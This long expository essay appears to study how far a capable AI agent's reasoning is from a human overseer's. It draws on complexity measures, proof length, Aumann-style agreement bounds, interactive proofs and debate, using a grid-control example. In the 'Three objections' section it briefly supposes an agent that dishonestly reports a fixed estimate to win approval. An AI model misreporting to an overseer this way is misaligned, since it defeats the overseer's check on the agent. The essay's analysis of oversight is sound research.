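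The logarithm comes from Levin search, a method of searching for programs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) describes it as running all short programs in turn and giving each a share of the time proportional to $2^{-|p|}$, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as much time. The search therefore finishes a program of length $|p|$ that needs $t$ steps after about $2^{|p|} \times t$ total steps, and the logarithm of that total is $|p| + \log_2 t$.

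Unlike $K$, this quantity is computable. Because a program can print $x$ directly, $Kt$ is at most roughly the length of $x$ plus its logarithm, so there are only finitely many programs and running times to try. $Kt$ also fixes the problem with proofs. *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search* (2021) measures the information in a proof by the smallest $Kt$, given the theorem, of any proof of it, so a proof that takes a long search to find no longer counts as containing almost no information.

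For a human overseer, though, the formula gives too little weight to time. A message of 200 bits that takes $2^{60}$ steps to unpack has a total of 260, while one of 10,000 bits that takes $2^{14}$ steps has a total of 10,014, so the short message scores better. But at a billion steps a second, the short message takes more than 36 years to unpack, and the long one takes less than a thousandth of a second.

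A better version for someone with a deadline sets a time limit $t$ in advance and uses the shortest program that produces $x$ from $y$ within that limit. With any limit between $2^{14}$ and $2^{60}$ steps, only the long message qualifies. Converting steps into minutes would still require data on how fast people read and think.

### Counting examples

Another approach is to count the examples a learner needs. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, study a helpful teacher who chooses labelled examples for a learner. The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples needed to rule out every other concept the learner is considering.

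The measure suits item 7, that beyond some load no stable voltage exists. Suppose the manager already accepts that this limit exists and lies between 0 and 1,280 megawatts, and wants to know it to within 10. Two well-chosen examples are enough, one evening when the grid held at 940 megawatts and another when it collapsed at 950. If she chose the test loads herself and halved the range each time, she would need seven tests. With randomly chosen evenings, she would need roughly a hundred. Zhu (2012), in *A Computational Teaching Theory for Bayesian Learners*, uses the same kind of threshold to show how many fewer examples a learner needs with a teacher.

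Counting missing information in bits can rank gaps differently from counting it in examples. Suppose at most one of 40 lines is faulty. "Line 7 is faulty" and "no line is faulty" are two of 41 possibilities, and if all are equally likely, each takes about 5.4 bits. But one reading shows that line 7 is faulty, while showing that every line is sound takes 40 readings, by a result in *Optimal Collusion-Free Teaching* (2019). The difference can be much larger, since Servedio (2001) proves in *On the Limits of Efficient Teachability* that some concepts with short formulas need exponentially many examples.

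Teaching dimension assumes that the learner starts with a known set of hypotheses and discards each one as soon as an example contradicts it. Real learners also favor some hypotheses over others. If the manager assumes that no line is faulty until she sees otherwise, she needs no readings, rather than 40, to conclude that none is. If voltage collapse is not among her hypotheses, no number of examples will lead her to it, and she may blame a broken switch for what happened on the 950-megawatt evening.

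### Ranking gaps and proving limits

Bits are most useful for comparing gaps. If the same estimator, with the same account of what the manager knows, gives 300 bits for one argument and 30,000 for another, the agent can reasonably expect the second to take more explaining. A difference between 300 and 350 means little, since a different estimator could reverse the order.

The theory also sets limits that hold for every method of explanation. There are $2^{1000}$ possible sets of readings that take 1,000 bits to write out, but fewer than $2^{990}$ messages shorter than 990 bits, so those messages can distinguish fewer than one in a thousand of the sets. Nothing the manager knew before the readings came in changes this. If every set is equally likely and she needs all the readings, no agent, however capable, can reliably convey them in much less than 1,000 bits. To send much less, the agent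 would have to find a decision that depends on fewer of the readings.

Showing that a particular explanation could not have been shorter is harder. Bédard notes that any consistent set of axioms can prove only finitely many programs to be the shortest for their output. An agent therefore usually cannot prove to its overseer that its explanation was as short as possible, although anyone can show that it wasn't by finding a shorter one.

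Counting bits doesn't measure how long the manager will need to understand the information. A list of meter readings and the definition of an unfamiliar concept may each take 300 bits, but she might read the list in half a minute and still not understand the definition by the end of her shift.

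## Proof length, and how one new concept can shorten an argument

Proof theory, the branch of logic that studies proofs, can measure the reasoning in an explanation, which a count of bits leaves out. If we treat an explanation as a proof from premises the overseer already accepts, the inferential distance to a conclusion is the length of the shortest such proof.

That length depends on the proof system, meaning the rules for what counts as a step. A proof is usually a list of lines. Each line is either an axiom, which the system takes for granted, or follows from earlier lines by one of the rules. Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, gives one property that every proof system must have, which is that a computer can check efficiently whether a given text proves a given statement. For a system $P$, accepted premises $\Gamma$ and a conclusion $q$, the distance is

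$$d_P(\Gamma, q) = \min\{|\pi| : \pi \text{ proves } q \text{ from } \Gamma \text{ in } P\}.$$

Here $|\pi|$ is the number of symbols in the proof. The number of lines is a rougher measure, because a single line can be very long.

Proof complexity studies how long the shortest proofs have to be, and its results limit what an agent can know about the distance to its own conclusion. First-order logic allows statements about every object or some object, and Pudlak notes that no computable function of a provable statement limits the size of its shortest proof. Even propositional logic, which has only connectives such as "and" and "not", may need very long proofs. Cook and Reckhow proved in 1979 that some propositional proof system has reasonably short proofs of all valid statements only if two classes of problems, NP and coNP, are the same, which is unsolved. As with bits, the agent usually has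 only an upper limit, the length of the shortest proof it has found.

### What lemmas save

Suppose a property holds of 0, and whenever it holds of a number, it holds of the next one. Proving directly that it holds of 1,024 takes 1,024 uses of this rule. A shorter proof first establishes a lemma: whenever the property holds of a number, it holds of the number two higher. Using that lemma twice proves a lemma for jumps of four, using the new one twice proves a lemma for jumps of eight, and the tenth lemma gives a jump of 1,024. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) works through the general case, in which $2^n$ uses of the rule shrink to a number of steps proportional to $n$.

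Logicians call the rule that allows this a cut. It lets a proof establish a statement in one place and use it in another. Gerhard Gentzen proved in 1935 that any proof in his system can be rewritten mechanically without cuts, a result called cut elimination. Every formula in the rewritten proof is already part of the statement it proves, as *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* explains, so a cut-free explanation would never introduce anything that was not already in the question.

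Removing cuts can make a proof much longer. *Introducing Quantified Cuts in Logic with Equality* (2014) cites theorems that have a proof of length $n$ with cuts but no cut-free proof shorter than $2_n$, where $2_0 = 1$ and $2_{n+1} = 2^{2_n}$. The sequence begins 1, 2, 4, 16, 65,536, and the next term has 19,729 digits. Pudlak states the same result by saying that no fixed number of repeated exponentials bounds the growth.

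In "Don't Eliminate Cut", quoted in *Explosion and Cut Required*, the logician George Boolos says that lemmas are the most significant advantage of natural deduction, a proof system modelled on everyday argument, over a cut-free rival. He thought they mattered more than how closely a system imitates ordinary reasoning. But a lemma only helps if the proof uses it well. In *Studying proof data with proof theory*, Aryal (2026) found that 40% of the formal proofs he examined from OpenAI's library of AI-written mathematics were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib, the main library for the proof checker Lean.

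### Two plus two

Metamath is a public library of computer-checked proofs that go back to the axioms of set theory. Its proof that 2 + 2 = 4, *Theorem 2p2e4* (1999), has ten steps, which rewrite 2 as 1 + 1, 3 as 2 + 1 and 4 as 3 + 1 and then move the brackets.

Those ten steps cite earlier theorems, which cite others. The full proof involves 2,913 subtheorems with a total of 26,323 steps, and the longest path back to an axiom is 184 layers deep. It is this long partly because the library treats 2 and 4 as complex numbers, which take many steps to construct. Without reusing general theorems, the proof would have to derive each case from the axioms, which would take about $7.4 \times 10^{28}$ steps. At one step a second, a reader would need a little over seven hours for the version with reuse and more than a hundred billion times the age of the universe for the version without it.

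The count also depends on what the reader already accepts. In *Trying to understand 2p2e4*, a post on the project's forum, Anarcocap-socdem (2024) asked why the Metamath program reported only 619 subtheorems and 84 layers. The library normally takes the basic facts about complex numbers as axioms, and the larger figures come from also tracing those facts back to set theory.

### Gödel's speed-up theorem

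Lemmas shorten proofs within one system, but moving to a stronger system can shorten them further. Kurt Gödel showed this in 1936 for a sequence of systems $Z_1, Z_2, Z_3, \ldots$. The first is about numbers, the next also covers sets of numbers, the one after that sets of such sets, and so on. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, states the theorem as follows. Choose any computable function $g$, however fast it grows. Then there are infinitely many statements for which

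$$k > g(l),$$

where $k$ is the length of the shortest proof in $Z_n$ and $l$ the length of the shortest proof in $Z_{n+1}$.

A standard example uses Peano arithmetic, the usual first-order axioms for whole numbers, and this sentence: "Peano arithmetic has no proof of this sentence with fewer than a googolplex of symbols." (A googol is 1 followed by 100 zeros, and a googolplex is 1 followed by a googol of zeros.) If a shorter proof existed, Peano arithmetic could also prove that it existed, contradicting the sentence. So if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the sentence is true. Peano arithmetic can prove it by checking every shorter text in turn, but that proof has at least a googolplex of symbols. A system strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent can use the short argument above instead.

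### Boolos's curious inference

The example above refers to its own proofs, which ordinary arguments rarely do. Boolos published a more natural one in "A Curious Inference" (1987). It has five premises:

1. $f(n, 1) = s1$ for every $n$.
2. $f(1, sx) = ssf(1, x)$ for every $x$.
3. $f(sn, sx) = f(n, f(sn, x))$ for every $n$ and $x$.
4. $D(1)$.
5. For every $x$, if $D(x)$ then $D(sx)$.

The conclusion is $D(f(ssss1, ssss1))$. If we read $s$ as "the next number after", then $ssss1$ is 5. If we also read $D$ as any property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next, the conclusion is that $f(5,5)$ has that property. Premises 1 to 3 make $f$ grow extremely fast.

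| | $x=1$ | $x=2$ | $x=3$ | $x=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(1,x)$ | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| $f(2,x)$ | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| $f(3,x)$ | 2 | 4 | 16 | 65,536 |
| $f(4,x)$ | 2 | 4 | 65,536 | A stack of 65,536 2s |

Each row repeats the operation of the row above, so doubling becomes powers of 2, and powers of 2 become stacks of powers ($2^{2^{2^2}}$ is a stack of four 2s). A stack of five 2s has 19,729 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80 digits.

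The conclusion follows in first-order logic because $f(5,5)$ is a whole number and repeated use of premise 5 eventually reaches every whole number. But each use moves only one number ahead, so a first-order derivation roughly has to work out $f(5,5)$ as a 1 with the right number of $s$'s in front and then apply premise 5 that many times. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues, 2022) reports that in cut-free systems, which don't allow lemmas, the number of steps is comparable to $f(5,5)$. Boolos worked with the system in Benson Mates's textbook *Elementary Logic*, which does allow lemmas, and proved that every derivation there still has at least $f(4,4)$ symbols. That number is the stack of 65,536 2s, so no one could ever write such a derivation down.

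Second-order logic also allows statements about every set of objects, and under its comprehension principle, any condition one can state defines a set. *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL* (Ketland, 2025) gives a plainer version of Boolos's second-order proof. In this proof, a set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains $x$, also contains $sx$. $N$ is the set of things that belong to every inductive set.

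1. $N$ is itself inductive, and every inductive set includes all of $N$.
2. By premises 4 and 5, the things with property $D$ form an inductive set, so everything in $N$ has property $D$.
3. Call $x$ good if $f(x,y)$ is in $N$ for every $y$ in $N$. To show that 1 is good, consider the set of all $y$ for which $f(1,y)$ is in $N$. It contains 1, because $f(1,1) = s1$. If it contains $y$, it contains $sy$, because $f(1,sy) = ssf(1,y)$. The set is therefore inductive and includes all of $N$.
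4. If $x$ is good, so is $sx$. Consider the set of all $y$ for which $f(sx,y)$ is in $N$. It contains 1, because $f(sx,1) = s1$. If it contains $y$, then $f(sx,sy) = f(x,f(sx,y))$, which is in $N$ because $x$ is good. This set is inductive too.
5. The good things therefore form an inductive set, which includes all of $N$. Since $ssss1$ is in $N$, it is good, so $f(ssss1,ssss1)$ is in $N$ and has property $D$.

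The proof never calculates $f(5,5)$. According to Ketland's 2005 article, Boolos's version fills less than a page when written out without abbreviations. For the 2025 paper, Ketland split the plainer version into fourteen lemmas, and the proof assistant Isabelle verified each quickly.

The hard part is finding the definitions. Benzmüller and colleagues gave the problem to automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, and none could solve it without help. Once the researchers supplied definitions of an inductive set and of membership in $N$, several provers found the lemmas and the proof on their own. With the two definitions combined into one, a prover called E took a few milliseconds. *Who Finds the Short Proof?* describes full automation as within reach, but four years later, *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) still describes a person supplying the definition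 by hand.

### When a concept pays for itself

An argument can fit on a page if the listener can reason about inductive sets, but without that concept, the length of the argument for the same conclusion can be a number too large to write down. The prerequisite graph for the grid example could not show that adding an item might shorten the argument, because its list of items was fixed in advance.

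Suppose the agent justifies the power cut without the idea of voltage collapse. It shows the manager ten simulations, one for each line whose failure tonight would bring the voltage down, and each takes her 20 seconds. If she knew items 5 to 7, the agent could instead show her one figure, the margin between tonight's load and the point of collapse, which would also take her 20 seconds. Teaching her those items takes 300 seconds. On the first evening, the explanation takes 320 seconds with the concept and 200 without it. After two evenings the totals are 340 and 400 seconds, and after fifty they are 1,300 and 10,000. In general, a concept that takes time $c$ to teach and cuts each explanation from $b$ to $a$ saves time overall after more than $c/(b-a)$ uses.

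This assumes that she remembers the concept and that later warnings are of the same kind. If she forgets it between warnings, she spends the 300 seconds again each time. Teaching her during the first warning also saves no time on that warning, so the agent or the utility would do better to teach her on a quiet day.

Switching to a stronger system takes no time in logic, but a person has to learn the system and may have reasons to refuse it. Ketland points out that stronger systems usually assume that more things exist, such as sets. He argues that nominalists, philosophers who deny that numbers and sets exist, cannot justify Boolos's inference by their own standards, because the only proof short enough to read relies on sets. A new concept can therefore introduce a premise gap. For example, the margin to collapse comes from a model of the grid, and a manager who distrusts the model has no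 reason to accept the figure.

### Where explanations differ from proofs

Explanations to an overseer are rarely deductive, and most of their steps add some doubt, whereas a valid step in a proof adds none. If each of six independent steps is 95% certain, the chance that all six hold is only 74%. A longer argument made of safer steps may therefore deserve more confidence than a shorter one. Two separate arguments for the same conclusion may also deserve more confidence than one, although in a proof the second would only add length.

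People also accept steps of very different sizes. In Ketland's example, 100 people in a room each live in one of 99 houses on a street, so at least two of them share a house. He estimates that the shortest derivation of this in first-order logic, without any reference to numbers, has more than $10^8$ symbols. Yet the non-mathematicians he asked about inferences like this called them obvious. People also see easily that Boolos's own inference is valid, and he took this as strong evidence that first-order systems are a poor model of how people recognise what follows from what.

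The evidence is informal and has two possible explanations. People may already reason with numbers and collections, in which case proof length is a good measure as long as the agent uses the overseer's system rather than a textbook one. Or people may judge by resemblance to familiar cases, in which case an invalid step that looked similar would seem just as obvious to them. The agent cannot tell which explanation is right from the overseer's reply of "obviously".

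The agent's choice of textbook system matters less. Pudlak notes that a proof in one commonly used system with cuts can be translated into another with at most polynomial growth in length. That growth can still be large, since a translation that squares the length turns a proof of 100 symbols into one of 10,000.

The shortest proof may also be the hardest to follow. Pudlak compares a proof to a lecture in which each lemma has to stay on the blackboard until its last use, so the space a proof needs is a separate measure from its length. In Boolos's short proof, the reader has to keep $N$ and the good things in mind while following one induction inside another. The first-order derivation, which is too long to write out, mostly repeats the same easy step. According to Metamath's site, anyone with patience can check each line of a proof, but a high-level understanding still takes years of study.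 An overseer could check all 26,323 steps for 2 + 2 = 4 without learning why the library builds numbers the way it does.

### Restoring the steps an agent skips

Perhaps a more capable agent simply takes larger steps. The overseer's proof would then be the agent's proof with the skipped steps restored. The grid agent's warning about voltage collapse fits this description, because it leaves out items 5 to 7.

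When an agent fills in the steps it skipped, the length of the argument depends on whether the overseer can reuse what she learns. Suppose a conclusion rests on a chain of 20 lemmas, each using the one below it twice. The overseer reads 20 short proofs if she learns each lemma once, but she reads the bottom lemma's proof more than half a million times if the agent writes out every lemma again wherever it is used. An agent that knows many lemmas can therefore seem very far from an overseer who could easily follow its argument by learning the lemmas in order.

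Filling in omitted steps is not enough to make Boolos's inference followable for the overseer. A first-order derivation exists, and in principle it uses only concepts she already has, but it is too long for the agent to write out or for her to read, so she has to learn what an inductive set is. Stronger systems can also prove some statements that weaker ones cannot, and in those cases the weaker system has no proof to fill in.

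An agent may also have skipped no steps and instead reached its conclusion by recognising a pattern, as an experienced engineer might. It then has to construct an argument, which may be sound even if it does not describe how the agent got there. If the agent cannot construct one, the overseer has a reason to withhold her approval.

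## How many messages two reasoners need to agree

An agent could also leave out the argument and report only its estimate, such as a 90% chance that the region loses power unless the utility cuts off the district. Ideal reasoners can reach agreement by exchanging only estimates, without either having to learn what the other knows, so this need not be a request for blind trust.

### Aumann's theorem

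Bayesians start with prior probabilities and update them by Bayes' rule as evidence arrives. Suppose two Bayesians start with the same probabilities, called a common prior, and then see different evidence. Suppose also that their current estimates are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that the two estimates must then be equal.

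Each reasoner's estimate changes when they hear the other's, so the two have to keep exchanging revised estimates until neither changes. Scott Aaronson calls this the standard protocol in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005). It always ends if there are finitely many possible states of the world.

In an invented version of the grid example, bad readings add 2/3 to the probability of a blackout, and only the agent can interpret them. A neighbour that cannot help adds 1/3, and only the manager knows whether the neighbour can help. The agent and the manager both start by giving each problem a probability of 1/2, and they treat the two as independent. Tonight the readings are bad and the neighbour can help.

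1. The agent's estimate is 2/3 plus half of 1/3, or 83%, and it reports this number.
2. The manager's estimate was 33%. She knows that with good readings the agent would have reported 17%, so the readings must be bad. She moves to 67% and says so.
3. The agent can tell that she would have said 100% if the neighbour could not help. It moves to 67% too.

They agree after two messages, although the manager still hasn't heard of reactive power. Aaronson uses the same function to show that in general both sides have to speak to reach agreement. If the agent alone had reported, its estimate would have stayed at 83% and hers at 67%.

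The manager could decode "83%" only because she knew what the agent would have reported in each case. The theorem assumes this knowledge for every possible state of the world, and Aaronson accepts that messages are useless without it. He defends the assumption by arguing that a full description of the world includes what each party believes. He leaves open how a brain could store a model of every state of another brain the same size. Knowing how the agent's estimates depend on the grid is a large part of the background that the manager seemed not to need.

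### Aaronson's bound

Aaronson began by suspecting that the conversation might take absurdly long, which would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. He found the opposite. Let $E_A$ and $E_B$ be the two parties' current estimates. They $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree if

$$\Pr\big[\,|E_A - E_B| > \varepsilon\,\big] \le \delta,$$

where the probability comes from their common prior. Under the standard protocol they reach this point after at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. For agreement within 0.1 with probability 0.9, that is 1,000 messages. The bound has no term for how much either of them knows.

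The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate, where the average is over all the states the common prior allows. When the manager hears the agent's estimate, she combines it with her own evidence. Her new estimate may be higher or lower than the agent's, but across all the cases in which the agent reports that number, hers averages out to the same number. It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[E_B^2] = \mathbb{E}[E_A^2] + \mathbb{E}[(E_B - E_A)^2].$$

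Until the two $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-agree, their estimates differ by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability greater than $\delta$, so the last term is greater than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Every message therefore raises the average square by more than $\delta\varepsilon^2$. Since an estimate lies between 0 and 1, its average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. In the grid example, the first message raises the average square from 13/36 to 14/36. This rise of 1/36 is the square of the gap between the two estimates at that point, which is always 1/6.

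The number of messages needed doesn't depend on how much the two parties know, because each message uses up part of the range between 0 and 1, and that range is the same for an expert and a novice. The parties never discuss evidence that wouldn't change the estimate. This is consistent with the earlier result that 1,000 bits of random readings take about 1,000 bits to convey, because the parties only have to agree on one number and never pass on the readings.

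A real number can have endless digits, so each message could carry a lot of information. Aaronson rules this out with a version in which the sender gives only "high", "medium" or "low", depending on how their estimate compares with that of an imaginary third person who has the same prior and hears every message but has no evidence. The bound keeps its form, but the constant in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce. The guarantee for the example above is therefore about three million short messages instead of 1,000 long ones.

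Some problems make the standard protocol take almost $1/\varepsilon^2$ messages. In Aaronson's construction, each message settles one disagreement and creates the next. A different protocol handles the same problem with two short messages, in which the parties add more noise to some parts than to others. Aaronson could not prove that any problem needs more than about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ bits whatever protocol is used.

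In the control room, the manager is more likely to answer "wait" than to give a probability such as 67%. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends Aaronson's result to parties who report only which action they would take. They agree after about $1/(\varepsilon\delta)$ rounds, or 100 for the same tolerances.

If the agent and its manager share a common prior, and the agent knows everything she knows and more, one message is enough. The agent states its estimate, and she should adopt it exactly, because it already takes her evidence into account. An agent that knows more can therefore be quicker to agree with. Real arguments don't work this way. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050 and Alice gives them 90%. If both are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's estimate to move, on average, to 90% once she has told him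 hers.

### Without a common prior

Aaronson concludes that the common prior is the assumption to give up. One defence of it, which he takes from Cowen and Hanson, is to trace two people's priors back to a time before whatever made them differ, when they were the same. But an AI agent and a duty manager never had the same prior. Another proposal is to give each possible history $x$ the probability $2^{-K(x)}$, where $K$ is Kolmogorov complexity. Aaronson objects that for events of similar complexity the answer would depend mostly on the choice of programming language. That choice can shift $K$ by a constant, which is also why small differences in bits are meaningless.

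Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, analyzed the case where each party has its own prior. He considers $N$ parties, some human and some AI, who must agree on $M$ questions, which he calls tasks. Each task has $D$ possible states, and a state is one complete way things might be. The prior distance $\nu$ between two parties is the sum, over all states, of the differences between their prior probabilities. It is zero if they have a common prior.

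Suppose neither the agent nor its manager can tell whether the grid is in state A or state B. The agent thinks A is three times as likely as B, and the manager thinks they are equally likely. No single prior could have produced both opinions. If the manager then learns enough to tell A from B, she no longer has to weigh one against the other. Nayebi's procedure relies on the conflict disappearing in this way.

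1. The parties exchange estimates. As long as they disagree, some message eventually surprises a listener, who can then tell apart states that looked the same before.
2. They check whether one prior could have produced everybody's current beliefs. If none could, they go back to step 1.
3. Otherwise they take that prior as common to all of them, which changes nobody's current beliefs, and continue with Aaronson's protocol.

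Each party can separate $D$ states at most $D-1$ times, so the number of messages before step 3 is at most proportional to $D$. For one task and two parties, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives a total of

$$O\!\left(D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}\right),$$

where $O$ means "at most a constant times". The general bound in the version published a year later, Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, is $O(MN^2D + M^3N^7/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2))$, which has the same form when $M=1$ and $N=2$.

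Twenty yes-or-no facts about the grid, such as whether each of twenty lines is in service, give $D = 2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ possible states. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and constants ignored, the bounds compare as follows.

| Case | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common prior, upper bound | $1/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ | 1,000 messages |
| Different priors, upper bound | $D + 1/(\varepsilon^2\delta^2)$ | 1,058,576 messages |
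| Different priors with $\nu = 0.1$, lower bound for one class of protocols | $D\nu + \log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | About 105,000 bits |
| Any protocol, lower bound | $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ | About 3 bits |

At one message a second, 1,000 messages take 17 minutes, which is already more than the manager has, and a million take 12 days.

The second term of Nayebi's bound is 10,000, ten times the figure for a common prior, because it divides by $\delta$ twice. The second division seems to come from a loose step in the proof, since Aaronson's theorem for several parties divides by $\delta$ only once. The difference that matters is $D$, which doubles with each additional yes-or-no fact, while with a common prior the extra fact adds nothing to the bound.

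The third row supports reading $D$ as a measure of the extra communication that different premises require. It applies to protocols that find a common prior roughly as described above and in which each bit of a message can change the odds by only a limited factor. The number of bits these protocols need grows with $D$ multiplied by $\nu$, so it falls to a few bits if the priors match. In these models, the agent's superior knowledge does not separately add to the number of bits, but it can matter indirectly, because an agent that distinguishes more states may make $D$ larger.

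The last row is a reason for caution. Nobody has shown that every protocol needs anything like a million messages, and Nayebi's own comparison of frameworks lists *Tractable Agreement Protocols* among those that don't assume a common prior. The dependence on $D$ could be specific to one way of reaching agreement.

A prior also has to cover much more than the premise gaps in the grid example. The manager's rule that a grid is safe if every line is within its limit could reflect a difference in priors, because it determines how she reads the evidence. If the neighbouring control room has told her it can help, that is evidence she can pass on in a short exchange.

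### Limited computing power and noisy messages

The results so far assume that both parties can do unlimited calculation. Aaronson also studies parties who can only work out the answer for any given state and draw random examples of the states that either party considers possible. They estimate probabilities from these samples. This fails if an estimate lies almost exactly on the boundary between two messages, because deciding which one to send could take an enormous number of samples.

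He solves this by having both parties add a little random noise to every estimate they report, so that being slightly wrong no longer matters. The noise is at most a fortieth of $\varepsilon$, and the bound only doubles, to $2/(\delta\varepsilon^2)$ messages. The proof works if small amounts of noise are more likely than large ones and the probability falls off smoothly, but not if all amounts within the range are equally likely.

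Computing each message is a much bigger problem. The number of samples needed to imitate an ideal Bayesian doesn't depend on how much either party knows, but it is exponential in $1/(\delta^3\varepsilon^6)$, and that expression is a billion when both tolerances are 0.1. Aaronson admits this is not practical. In an example from Nayebi, two parties with a common prior need only agree within 1/2, half the time, and imitate Bayesians only loosely. His formula still gives a number of steps with about 19 trillion digits. Without a common prior, the time is also exponential in $D$.

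Rare events make agreement hard for a related reason. If the parties' priors differ only about something with a one-in-a-million chance, a party that learns by sampling needs about a million samples before it is likely to encounter the disagreement. Nayebi concludes that oversight should concentrate on the states that matter most for safety, since covering all states evenly is infeasible. That advice helps only if somebody already knows which states those are, and people are unlikely to include a kind of blackout that nobody has seen.

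### Three objections

People are not Bayesians. Aaronson himself lists self-serving bias, mistrust, vagueness and arguing for sport among the reasons they depart from the model. Nayebi replies that the ideal case is a benchmark, and argues in slides for a June 2026 talk that designers should avoid anything that is already inefficient for ideal, cooperative reasoners. This is a fair defence of the lower bounds but not of the upper ones, because a guarantee that ideal reasoners will agree within 1,000 messages doesn't cover the manager. The lower bounds also don't apply to someone who stops reasoning. If the manager adopts whatever number the agent reports, they agree after one message, but her agreement provides no check on the agent.

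The two parties exchange probabilities rather than reasons, so they can agree and still miss the answer. Suppose the region goes dark if exactly one of two switches is open. The agent can see the first switch and the manager the second, and each is independently open with probability 1/2. Both estimate 50%, so they agree immediately, and exchanging estimates forever would not change that. If they told each other what they saw, two short messages would settle the question. Aaronson deliberately sets accuracy aside, and according to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), one question his paper leaves open is when the agreed estimate is approximately correct.

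A partial reply is that the parties can choose what to agree about. Nayebi points out that his framework covers agreement on the best action, and an overseer could also ask for agreement on a series of smaller questions. But each question counts as another task, and both his upper and lower bounds grow with the number of tasks.

Finally, agreement depends on honest reports. The manager inferred that the readings were bad because an honest agent would otherwise have reported 17%. An agent that wanted the cut for some other reason could report 83% every night. Nayebi answers that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder, which again defends the lower bounds but does not protect the manager.

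### Convincing a checker who does not trust the speaker

Interactive proofs protect against a dishonest speaker. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a checker who has little, can choose questions at random, and doesn't trust the prover. An honest prover must be able to convince the checker of any true statement, and no prover may have more than a small probability of convincing the checker of a false one.

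IP is the class of yes-or-no questions that such an exchange can settle when the checker's work is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved in 1990, building on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan, that

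$$\mathrm{IP} = \mathrm{PSPACE}.$$

PSPACE contains questions that seem far too hard for the checker to answer alone. For example, every valid statement of propositional logic has a short interactive proof, though some may have no reasonably short written proof.

The main tool is the sum-check protocol, which lets the checker confirm a huge total without adding it up. Here is a tiny invented case. Let $x$ and $y$ be 1 if a line is out of service and 0 if it isn't, and suppose the number of districts that go dark is

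$$g(x,y) = 3xy + 2x + y.$$

The agent claims that the total over all four combinations is 9.

1. The agent sends $7X + 1$, which it claims is the total of $g(X,0)$ and $g(X,1)$. The checker puts in 0 and 1 and gets $1 + 8 = 9$, as claimed.
2. The checker picks a random number for $X$, say 5. The formula gives 36, and the checker asks the agent to justify that.
3. The agent sends $16Y + 10$, which it claims is $g(5,Y)$. Putting in 0 and 1 gives $10 + 26 = 36$.
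4. The checker picks a random number for $Y$, say 4. The formula gives 74. The checker now works out $g(5,4)$ directly, gets 74, and accepts.

Suppose the agent had falsely claimed a total of 10. It could not send $7X+1$ in the first step, because the numbers would not add up to 10, so it might send $6X+2$. That formula agrees with the true one only at $X=1$. If the checker randomly picks any other value, the agent has to defend a false number in the next step, and the checker's final calculation will almost certainly expose the false claim.

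For twenty lines, computing the total directly takes over a million calculations of $g$, but the protocol takes twenty rounds and one calculation. The real protocol uses remainders after division by a large prime instead of ordinary numbers. If that prime is about two billion and no variable in $g$ is raised to a power higher than 2, a false claim goes undetected with probability at most one in 50 million.

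At the end, the checker has a justified belief that the total is right, but she has learned almost nothing else. The random numbers don't describe possible situations, since a line cannot be "5" out of service. She still doesn't know which combinations of outages are dangerous, or why, so the inferential distance to the reasons is as long as it was before.

She can gain it only because both sides have the same exact formula for $g$. The prover's messages come from manipulating that formula, and the checker has to calculate it at values that make no physical sense. If $g$ is a black box that gives answers without showing how it gets them, the equality of IP and PSPACE can fail. Nayebi makes this point about human judges, whose verdicts nobody can write down as a formula. "The utility cannot count on its neighbour" has no formula either, and even a perfect proof about $g$ doesn't show that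 $g$ describes the real grid. Debate between two AI systems is an attempt to keep some of the guarantee with a person as the judge, and experiments with real judges are needed to find out how much remains.

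## Whether the gap widens as AI systems become more capable

Experiments with judges also bear on whether each new generation of AI systems will be harder to follow than the last.

Some researchers expect the gap to widen because a stronger reasoner links more steps together and writes fewer of them down. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) points out that developers train reasoning models mainly to get the final answer right. That training does not reward steps that only a weaker reader needs. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the worry with a superhuman AI that writes code so terse that people cannot check it.

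The rival view is that more capable AI systems may also be better at explaining their reasoning. Kirchner and colleagues are hopeful that developers can train very capable models to write solutions that people can check. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, who in 2018 proposed debate between AI systems, assumed that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, stronger debaters should make the truth easier to find.

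Both expectations could be right. The distance $d(K,q)$ depends only on what the overseer knows, $K$, and the conclusion, $q$, so a more capable agent cannot lengthen the shortest explanation of a given conclusion. It may find a shorter explanation than a weaker agent would, or it may leave out more of the steps. But it will also reach conclusions that a weaker agent would have missed, and these may be farther from what the overseer knows.

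Suppose a newer grid agent could predict tonight's voltage collapse an hour ahead from how two generators and the steelworks interact, and the manager lacked nine items of the agent's argument instead of six. The inferential distance would be greater, but she would have 400 seconds for each missing item instead of 100.

### Handing a strong model's reasoning to a weak one

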